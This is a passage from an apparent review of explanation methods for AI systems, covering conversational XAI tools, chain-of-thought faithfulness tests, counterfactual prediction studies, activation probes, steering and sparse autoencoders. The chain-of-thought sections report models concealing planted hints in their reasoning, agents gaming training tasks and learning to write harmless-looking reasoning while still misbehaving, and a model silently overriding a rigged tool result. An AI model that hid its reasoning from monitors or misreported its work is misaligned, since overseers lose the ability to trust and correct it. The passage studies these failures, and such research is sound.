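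Barbu and colleagues remove the problem by never sending results to the language model. The model writes the function calls and a sentence describing what it will do, and fixed templates then display the results. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the model. But replies can be less direct. One participant in their user study noted that asking for the single most important factor tended to produce a ranked table.

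### Unfaithful explanations behind the conversation

Even if the language model calls the right function and reports the result accurately, the result may be wrong about the model being explained. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not test for this. Their figures of 91.5 to 93.6 percent measure only whether SimXAI's replies matched the tool's output, not whether the explanations were faithful to that model.

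The attributions in the table are exact for the loan formula, so this problem doesn't arise. But the SHAP setting that fills in missing features with likely values can attribute part of a refusal to job changes, which the formula doesn't use. If a language model accurately put that attribution into words, the applicant would wrongly learn that changing jobs had counted against them. No check on the wording would catch the error, because the sentence matches the tool's output.

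TalkToModel includes a partial safeguard. When a user asks why the model made a prediction, it runs SHAP and four versions of LIME. It then slightly changes the features that each explanation ranks highest, and answers with the explanation whose top features move the prediction most. In Slack and colleagues' tests, this selection procedure scored better than any single method on most measures, but the tests also worked by changing features, which favoured the procedure. The chosen explanation could still be poor, because the procedure only picks the best of five candidates.

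A one-sentence answer depends heavily on the choice of explanation method. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A chatbot asked for the main reason for a decision would name a different feature depending on which method its developers had connected, and the user would have no sign that another answer was possible.

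A faithful result can also mislead someone who takes it as complete. Pratama and Tseng's model gave previous defaults almost no direct weight, because an internal loan grade already reflected them. If a refused applicant asked whether an old default had mattered, the answer "hardly at all" would match the model's direct use of that feature, but the default could still have led to the refusal through its effect on the grade.

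### What users gain from asking

Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI with 30 people recruited online who had no special expertise. Each person used, in random order, the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI handled the dialogue. With each system, they answered nine multiple-choice questions about a diabetes dataset and a model's predictions. Both versions used the same data, model and explanation methods.

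People answered 53.3 percent of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 84.1 percent with SimXAI, counting "unable to answer" as wrong. Excluding those responses, the figures were 59.0 and 92.1 percent. People also needed about half as many messages per correct answer with SimXAI, and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

This is good evidence that SimXAI makes it easier to get answers from the same software. It is weaker evidence that people understood the model better, because they could consult the chatbot while answering and most questions required them to look something up, such as a patient's glucose value or the model's prediction. The study also had no group without explanations. TalkToModel's users did far worse than in Slack and colleagues' study, perhaps because some of the new questions were follow-ups with words like "it", which TalkToModel handles badly.

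*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool-calling chatbot with a fixed set of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals using a deliberately flawed model and charts of how each feature affected its output. While practising, one group could question the chatbot and the other could read the fixed questions and answers, but neither had this help during the test. The groups did not differ in how accurately they predicted rentals, how well they understood the model or how well they recognised where it went wrong. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample. Participants also made little use of either kind of help, so heavier use might still have a benefit.

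Conversation seems to help people find the explanation for a particular case. Barbu and colleagues asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature had contributed most to a patient's predicted risk. With the chatbot, four named the top feature for that patient. With a dashboard that showed local and global charts side by side, all five instead named the most important feature for the model as a whole. In Slack and colleagues' study, mistakes with the dashboard also clustered around questions of this kind.

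Making it easy to ask questions can be harmful if people trust the answers too readily. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) report an experiment on loan decisions in which a chatbot powered by a language model increased overreliance. Users can also lose track of which AI they are judging. When Barbu and colleagues asked what model had made the heart disease predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat, although the predictions came from a small decision tree. A bank could reduce this confusion by labelling each number with its source, for example "calculated by the loan model", and showing it separately from the chatbot's own words.

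## Explanations that language models write about themselves

When people ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, it usually writes the explanation itself, without calling any explanation software. This text is called a self-explanation. Suppose a loan officer pastes the refused applicant's details into a general chatbot, which has no connection to the bank's loan model, and asks whether to grant the loan. The chatbot answers no and adds that a debt ratio of 40 percent is too high. A self-explanation written after the answer is a post-hoc explanation. Steps that the model writes out before the answer form a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and many chatbots show users this text or a summary of it.

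### Why a convincing explanation can be unfaithful

A language model produces both its answer and its explanation by repeatedly predicting the next word. When the officer asks "why?", the model continues a text that already contains the applicant's details and the word "no". Several reasons would fit that text and, unlike in MYCIN, nothing in the process ties the reason the model gives to the computation that led to the refusal. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models also learn to explain by imitating people's explanations of human decisions. Their explanations may therefore describe how a person would have reached the answer.

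A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can leave out part of what it did, even in simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school, and left out the lookup. Barez and colleagues think such gaps arise partly because many components of these networks work on a problem at once, while a written account can follow only one line of reasoning at a time.

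*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same question from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence about whether its explanations are faithful.

Many researchers treat chains of thought as accounts of how a model works. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and in 21.7 percent of them the method or safety argument depended on the text being faithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40 percent.

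### The hint test

The true cause of a model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers plant one and check whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
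4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with several kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

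Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little to do with model size, but the kind of hint mattered a lot.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
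| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. A different way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

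Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A keyword search is crude, and a short answer leaves things out, but an interface that hides the reasoning would still hide most of these acknowledgements.

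Chatbots that can read a user's files and emails may respond to information the user never typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

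When answers followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer if the evidence for that preference came through a tool rather than the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also mentioned the tailoring less often if they had to infer the preference. If David's travel assistant had found his liking for the outdoors in his inbox, its reasoning would have been less likely to mention it than if he had typed it. Telling the models to give the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in unmentioned tailoring between tools and messages for seven models, but widened it for four.

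An omission doesn't prove that the rest of an explanation is false. If the officer mentions that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the chatbot writes only about debt, the debt may still have influenced its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints more often when given a larger reasoning budget, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings.

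This is a good reason not to read the failure rate as the share of explanations that are made up. But an explanation that left out the manager's remark would still mislead the officer if the chatbot would have approved the loan without it. A chain of thought that passes the test by mentioning the hint can still contain other steps that had no effect on the answer.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

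A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. To test an explanation, the researchers generate related questions, ask people to predict the model's answers from the explanation, and compare these predictions with the real answers. They leave out questions for which the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. The explanation's precision is the share of the remaining predictions that are correct.

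GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 achieved a precision of about 80 percent on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there. Precision was unrelated to how factually correct and logical people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

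Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose readers predict the chatbot's loan decisions correctly 70 percent of the time without its explanations and 79 percent with them. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors.

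Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other language models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model and are not just sensible arguments for its answer.

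However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

People seem to gain less than these results suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly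 concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

In the same study, language models acting as predictors improved far more, by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, although they were tested on a larger set of questions. A developer who tests explanations only on other models could therefore overestimate how much the explanations help users. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between confidence and accuracy.

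Planted hints and yes-or-no questions are also far from ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

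The loan officer can check the chatbot's explanation in the same way, by changing the debt ratio from 40 to 20 percent and asking again. It is best to do this several times, because answers vary, and each time in a new conversation so the earlier refusal doesn't influence the result. If the chatbot refuses just as often, the debt ratio is probably not the main reason.

Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their response, and the models also improved on prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which would be more useful to most people, gave mixed results.

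Success on the hint test may not carry over well to more general questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that helps another model, the predictor, predict their answers. They instruct the predictor not to assume that the model will answer correctly. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method Hase and Potts tested gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

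### When written reasoning does real work

A chain of thought is most likely to be informative when the model can't solve the task without it. The model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so it can use an intermediate result several steps later. It may not need to do this for an easy question. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12". But when a complicated plan has many dependent steps, the model may have no way to keep track of them except by writing them down.

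Displayed reasoning is useful for catching misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who found that chains of thought could reveal when AI agents were gaming their training tasks. But when the training also rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the agents learned to write it while continuing to misbehave. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore have to be careful about rewarding how it looks.

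Even when reasoning helps a model, individual steps may not show how. For example, a model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction. Some models also do better when they produce meaningless filler before answering, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from extra computation rather than the meaning of the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research that examined models' activations and found that some settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning.

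An explanation can be worth reading even if it doesn't reveal the cause of the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still verify the diagnosis by checking the textbook argument. If the chatbot writes that the bank's policy limits debt ratios to 35 percent, the loan officer can look up the policy. This works as long as the officer treats the text as an argument to check. Checking it would not show, for instance, whether the chatbot was biased against the applicant.

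### Reasoning that users can edit

Long chains of thought are tedious to read, and users normally have to write a new prompt to correct a wrong assumption. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that displays the reasoning as a tree of topics. When a user asks where to travel over spring break, one branch might cover beach destinations, with quieter beaches below it. The user can edit, add or delete points and collapse a branch into a summary. Hippo then bases its answer on the edited tree. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the related parts of the reasoning.

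Hippo also pauses to ask for missing information about the user's situation. An early version asked users to confirm every point, which demanded too much attention, so the researchers limited the pauses to points that needed clarification.

In a study, 16 participants reported that the tree gave them more control over the reasoning, a better understanding of it and more awareness of its assumptions than a simpler editable interface did. They were also more confident in their final decisions. These are self-reports about decisions with no single right answer, so they do not show that the decisions were better. The tree can also introduce errors, because a language model divides the original text into topics.

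A user can roughly test whether a step in the chatbot's written reasoning mattered by deleting it. If the officer removes the point about debt and the chatbot still refuses the loan, that point was probably not essential. A changed answer is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write by itself, and that this alone can make the model behave unpredictably.

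Other interfaces draw the reasoning as a graph. *Vis-CoT* (2025) lets users intervene in the graph, and 24 people with a computing background tested it. The study used Llama-2-70B, which is far behind current models and doesn't write the long chains of thought that make such a display most useful. The interface in *Thought Anchors* (2025) draws larger circles for sentences that had more influence on the result and lines between sentences that affected each other. This addresses a weakness of a plain topic tree, which gives a decorative step as much prominence as an essential one.

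Some products, such as Perplexity, link claims in their answers to outside sources. A link lets the user check whether the source supports the claim, but it doesn't show that the model based the claim on that source. Links can also affect trust before anyone clicks on them. Pang and colleagues cite research in which the presence of sources influenced how credible people found an AI's output.

### Finding bad explanations in large collections

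A company whose chatbot writes thousands of explanations can't have people read them all. Developers often get another AI model to score them, but then they have to work out whether a low score means a bad explanation or a bad score. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, present a tool for investigating this, built for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. It calculates three scores for each explanation:

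- Visual fidelity is the share of its claims about the picture that a second model confirms.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly it supports the chosen answer over the other options.
- Concept attribution is the share of relevant things in the picture that it mentions.

Users see how each score is distributed across the dataset and can select ranges, such as high contrastiveness with low visual fidelity. The matching examples appear on a map that places similar ones close together. Clicking an example shows the picture, the explanation and the evidence behind each score.

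One explanation wrongly described a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was that they compete. It got full marks for concept attribution just for mentioning both animals. It scored only 0.33 for visual fidelity, partly because a picture can't confirm general claims about how animals live together. A developer who looked at either score alone could easily have misjudged what was wrong.

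In the user study, 16 AI researchers and practitioners, most of them doctoral students, looked for bad explanations and questionable scores. They spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface that contained the same kinds of information. On average, they found 2.44 potential problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, while the number of examples they opened did not differ significantly. They also felt that they understood the quality of the explanations better with ExCritique. But the experimenters counted every problem a participant raised without verifying it, so some may have been false alarms.

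None of the three scores measures faithfulness, because they compare the explanation with the picture and the answer options, not with the model's computation. The model in the study produced its answer first and its explanation afterwards. An explanation could therefore describe the picture accurately, support the answer well and score highly on all three measures, even if the model's answer depended on something else.

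## Showing and adjusting what happens inside a language model

A chatbot's written explanation can leave out what led to its answer. Another approach is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the conversation. In the loan formula, the intermediate numbers for the refused applicant are +2.4, −2.0 and +0.4, and each belongs to a named feature. A language model has far more intermediate numbers, all unlabelled. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers.

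*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a person can do with a model's internals. Inspecting means reading them without changing anything. Steering means shifting the model's behaviour along a scale by a chosen amount, for example from formal towards casual. Editing means making a targeted change, such as switching off one component or rewriting some of the model's weights. The border between steering and editing is blurry. For example, the paper classes a tool that caps activations in one direction as editing, although the tool does not change the weights.

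They placed 11 existing interfaces in this scheme and found that most were for expert auditors and researchers. Only three were for ordinary users, and of those only TalkTuner lets people change anything inside the model. The 11 are examples, not a full count. Two of the paper's authors also built the other two interfaces for ordinary users.

### Reading a direction and moving along it

Many properties of a conversation correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose a chatbot's activations consisted of only two numbers, and researchers wanted to know whether it treats a user as well off. They find that its activations average (4, 5) in conversations with well-off users and (1, 1) in conversations with poor users. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference vector v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

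The refused applicant now chats with the model, and the activation is a = (2, 1). Projecting it onto the direction gives a score:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖ = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2

The average well-off user scores 6.4 and the average poor user 1.4, so this activation is much more typical of a poor user. To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of v, scaled to a length of 1. With a strength of 4, the result is:

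a′ = (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2)

The score is now 6. Later layers continue from the shifted activation, so the chatbot may answer as if a richer person had asked.

A probe is a small classifier that also reads a direction, but it learns the direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, as the loan model does with its three features.

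Both methods keep only an activation's position along one line, so (−2, 4) scores 2, the same as (2, 1), although the two are far apart. The direction can also reflect something that accompanied the property in the examples. If the well-off users talked a lot about skiing, the score may partly measure skiing. A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Huang and colleagues point out that a hiring model's activations might reveal an applicant's gender without gender affecting its recommendation.

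Steering is a better test of cause because it shows whether changing the activation changes the output. But Huang and colleagues cite research in which steering vectors worked inconsistently on unfamiliar inputs and altered unrelated behaviour.

### TalkTuner and the chatbot's picture of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. A panel beside the chat shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with the most likely category and a confidence percentage for each. All four start as "unknown" and update during the conversation. If an estimate is wrong, the user can pin a category at 100 or 0 percent, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

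The system runs on Llama 2 Chat 13B. To get labelled examples, the researchers had language models play users with particular traits, which produced 13,900 invented conversations. When TalkTuner reads a trait such as age, it adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message. It then takes the activation x at the final token and computes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

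Here θ contains the probe's 5,120 weights. There is a separate probe for each category, such as "child" or "older adult". When the user pins a category, TalkTuner shifts the activations in ten of the model's layers:

x′ = x + N × v

N is the strength, which the researchers set to 8 in their tests. The direction v comes from a second set of probes, trained on the activation at the end of the user's message. These control probes were slightly worse at reading traits but better at changing answers. When the researchers used them to steer the model towards opposite traits, such as high and low education, GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct traits for 93 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 80 to 93 percent for the reading probes. The control therefore changes something closely related to the displayed number, but not exactly that number.

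Steering could change the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 94 to 98 percent for the probes on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the panel was right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women.

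The panel can accurately show what the model has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as female, which explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this. Such cases would count as failures in an accuracy figure based on users' real traits.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. When the same man lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to 8 days. Three people got more detailed answers with gender set to male. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its guesses about them were correct, but discovering stereotypes often reduced their trust. Five described the guesses shown in the panel as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy.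 Most of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so the study is better evidence of what such a panel can reveal than of how the public would react to it.

### Neural Transparency and the traits of a custom chatbot

TalkTuner displays the model's assumptions about the user. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents an interface that displays the chatbot's character instead. It is for people who create a custom chatbot by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. A prompt that asks for a supportive companion might produce a chatbot that agrees with everything.

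The interface covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic. For each pair, the researchers used another language model to help write contrasting system prompts, then collected 400 responses from a small Llama model. They discarded responses that didn't express the intended trait, averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other to get a difference vector. To predict a new chatbot's traits, the software projects the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto each difference vector, with the formula from the two-number example. It rescales the results so users can compare them and displays them as a sunburst, a circular chart in which stronger traits extend further outwards.

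The researchers checked the scores with prompts written to express a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and encouragement and 34 percent for hallucination. Sycophancy and hallucination were two of the three traits meant to warn users about safety, so the chart was least reliable for some of the traits where a warning would have been useful.

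In the user study, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed systematically from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. The study didn't compare the predictions with the chatbots' actual replies, so it is stronger evidence that people misjudged the model's internal scores than that they misjudged how the chatbots would behave. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme.

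About half of the participants saw the sunburst before chatting, and they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. After the chat, they trusted their chatbot slightly more than the other participants did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). But the increase in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often, and their final chatbots had similar traits. The sunburst also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

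Most reasonable prompts for a supportive chatbot probably work well enough, so the chart may have raised trust without changing behaviour because it confirmed that nothing needed fixing. A more worrying explanation is that people found it reassuring to see any chart, much as explanations with no content gave people a feeling of understanding in Eiband and colleagues' experiment.

Group averages can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare people whose chart reveals a problem with people whose chart doesn't. If the display is useful, the first group should trust the chatbot less and revise it more. TalkTuner's participants did respond to what they found, and they could correct the model with one click. Users of the sunburst had to rewrite the prompt, and one complained that small adjustments were hard because the whole character changed. A product team that measured only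 trust wouldn't learn whether users responded to problems or how easily they could correct them, and it might count it as a success if people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more.

### A display that follows the conversation

The sunburst describes a chatbot before anyone has talked to it, but the chatbot's behaviour can drift during a conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore built a version that updates after every message. It plots each trait over time and marks the message that caused the largest change. The score is now a · v / ‖v‖², which measures the projection in multiples of v. For the applicant's activation, that would be 10 / 25 = 0.4.

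The study's 246 participants first chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes with no display, then had a second chat with no display, the fixed sunburst or the live version. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on six traits. Ratings were closer to the model's average internal scores among people who had either display, and closer still with the live version. Both effects were modest. Only people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

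Karny and colleagues judged participants' ratings against the same internal scores that the displays showed, so some of the improvement probably comes from reading the chart. They reasonably reply that participants had to combine readings from a whole conversation and couldn't just copy one, but this doesn't show that the scores were right.

One participant looked at the fixed sunburst, which indicated slight empathy, and thought the chatbot was "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The internal empathy score had dropped sharply after the first part of the conversation, so the live version would have matched this participant's impression. Another participant ignored the live display, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers count this as a large error by the participant, but if the replies were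 kind, the score may have been measuring something other than empathy. The sycophancy score may not respond much to real sycophancy either. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised it by only 0.06.

### Setting preferences by steering

A person may want to adjust a chatbot without having found anything wrong with it. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, used steering to let people set preferences that are tedious to describe, such as how much they like to spend. Their formula has the same form as TalkTuner's:

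steered activation = h + d × v

Here h is the original activation and v is a direction from, say, budget to luxury. The user's preference determines d, which can be negative. In tests on five small open models, larger values of d produced answers that expressed the preference more strongly, but extreme values made the text worse. A slider that runs from −100 to 100 therefore has to map to a narrower range of d that doesn't degrade the particular model's text.

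The researchers compared three ways of setting d. With the first, people move a slider whenever they like. With the second, they choose between pairs of answers before the chat begins. If answer A has a strength of −50, answer B has a strength of 50 and the user slightly prefers B, the strength of A moves to the midpoint, 0. After two or three rounds, the system uses the average of the two strengths. With the third, the system adjusts d in the background when the user complains, for example that a suggestion is too expensive.

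Fourteen people used all three methods and an ordinary chatbot to plan gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals. The table shows how strongly the chatbot's answers correlated with the preferences people had stated beforehand, and how many people were most likely to use each version again.

| Way of setting the preference | Correlation with stated preference | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 0.11 | 0 |
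| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Choosing between pairs of answers | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning from the user's reactions | 0.26 | 5 |

Only the correlations for the slider and the paired choices were statistically significant. The 0.59 for paired choices may be due in large part to people correcting the chatbot in their messages, because the strength set by the procedure had almost no correlation with the answers they then received. One person, for example, ended up at −75, near the budget end, and had to keep asking for designer gifts.

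Participants did not rate any of the steered versions significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot for satisfaction or control. Bo and colleagues call the ordinary chatbot a weak baseline because it gave no help with writing prompts. A chatbot that asked questions such as "What's your budget?" might have done as well as the steered versions.

The interviews are more useful to designers than the ratings. People who liked the slider wanted to be in charge, while people who preferred the system that learned in the background found it less work. But one participant felt judged by its inferences, and others wanted a way to change what it had learned. A slider can also be hard to interpret, because the model may represent "luxury" differently from how the user understands it. Paired answers avoid this problem by showing the user what each setting does.

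### Sparse autoencoders and circuit graphs

With a probe or difference vector, someone first has to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary and each z is its strength, which is zero for most directions. Researchers call these directions features, though they are not inputs like income or debt ratio. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found many human-interpretable features in a single-layer language model, and researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models.

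The dictionary's directions have no labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and guess what they have in common. This guess can be wrong for other texts. The dictionary can also describe the same activation in several ways. Suppose it contains the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The applicant's activation, (2, 1), is 1.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the second, or 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. A common training method penalises the sum of these multipliers, so it would favour the first description, which has a sum of 2.5 rather than 3. That doesn't prove that the model uses those directions in its computation. Larger dictionaries may also split one concept into several, and some concepts may be missing altogether.

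*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that a direction's interpretability is a poor predictor of its usefulness for steering, so a direction with a clear label isn't necessarily a good control.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to change which verb a small model, GPT-2, preferred in a sentence by copying the strengths of five directions from another sentence. With a standard sparse autoencoder, this changed the preference as intended in none of the 512 sentences, and the best selection of directions succeeded in about 9 percent on average.

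A circuit graph shows how such directions affect one another and the output for one prompt and response. Its nodes are the active directions, and its arrows are their estimated effects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a direction for "ends in 91", active before the tool ran, outweighed one for "ends in 92". This suggests that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that.

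A graph of this kind covers a single response and carries over any mistakes in the dictionary and its labels. The arrows are estimates too, so they are worth testing by changing an activation. Circuit Tracer, a tool for researchers, lets users follow the connections through a graph, then alter activations and see what happens further along. Huang and colleagues explain that such tools give experts raw detail because experts need to test one hypothesis after another.

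Circuit Tracer is available through Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform where people can explore the directions that sparse autoencoders have found. Neuronpedia also has a demonstration that shows two chats side by side, one normal and one with activations capped to keep the model close to its usual assistant character. An ordinary user could follow this comparison without understanding the method, but would find a circuit graph much harder to follow.

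### Turning activations into text

The most readable tools translate activations into sentences. LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training examples come from conversations in which the answer is already known, for instance because the model had a hidden instruction to behave in a certain way.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that training such models on more varied tasks improved their performance on unfamiliar ones. In one example, a model had learned a game in which it gave hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it. The question-answering model, which they call an activation oracle, revealed both the word and the aim of the game.

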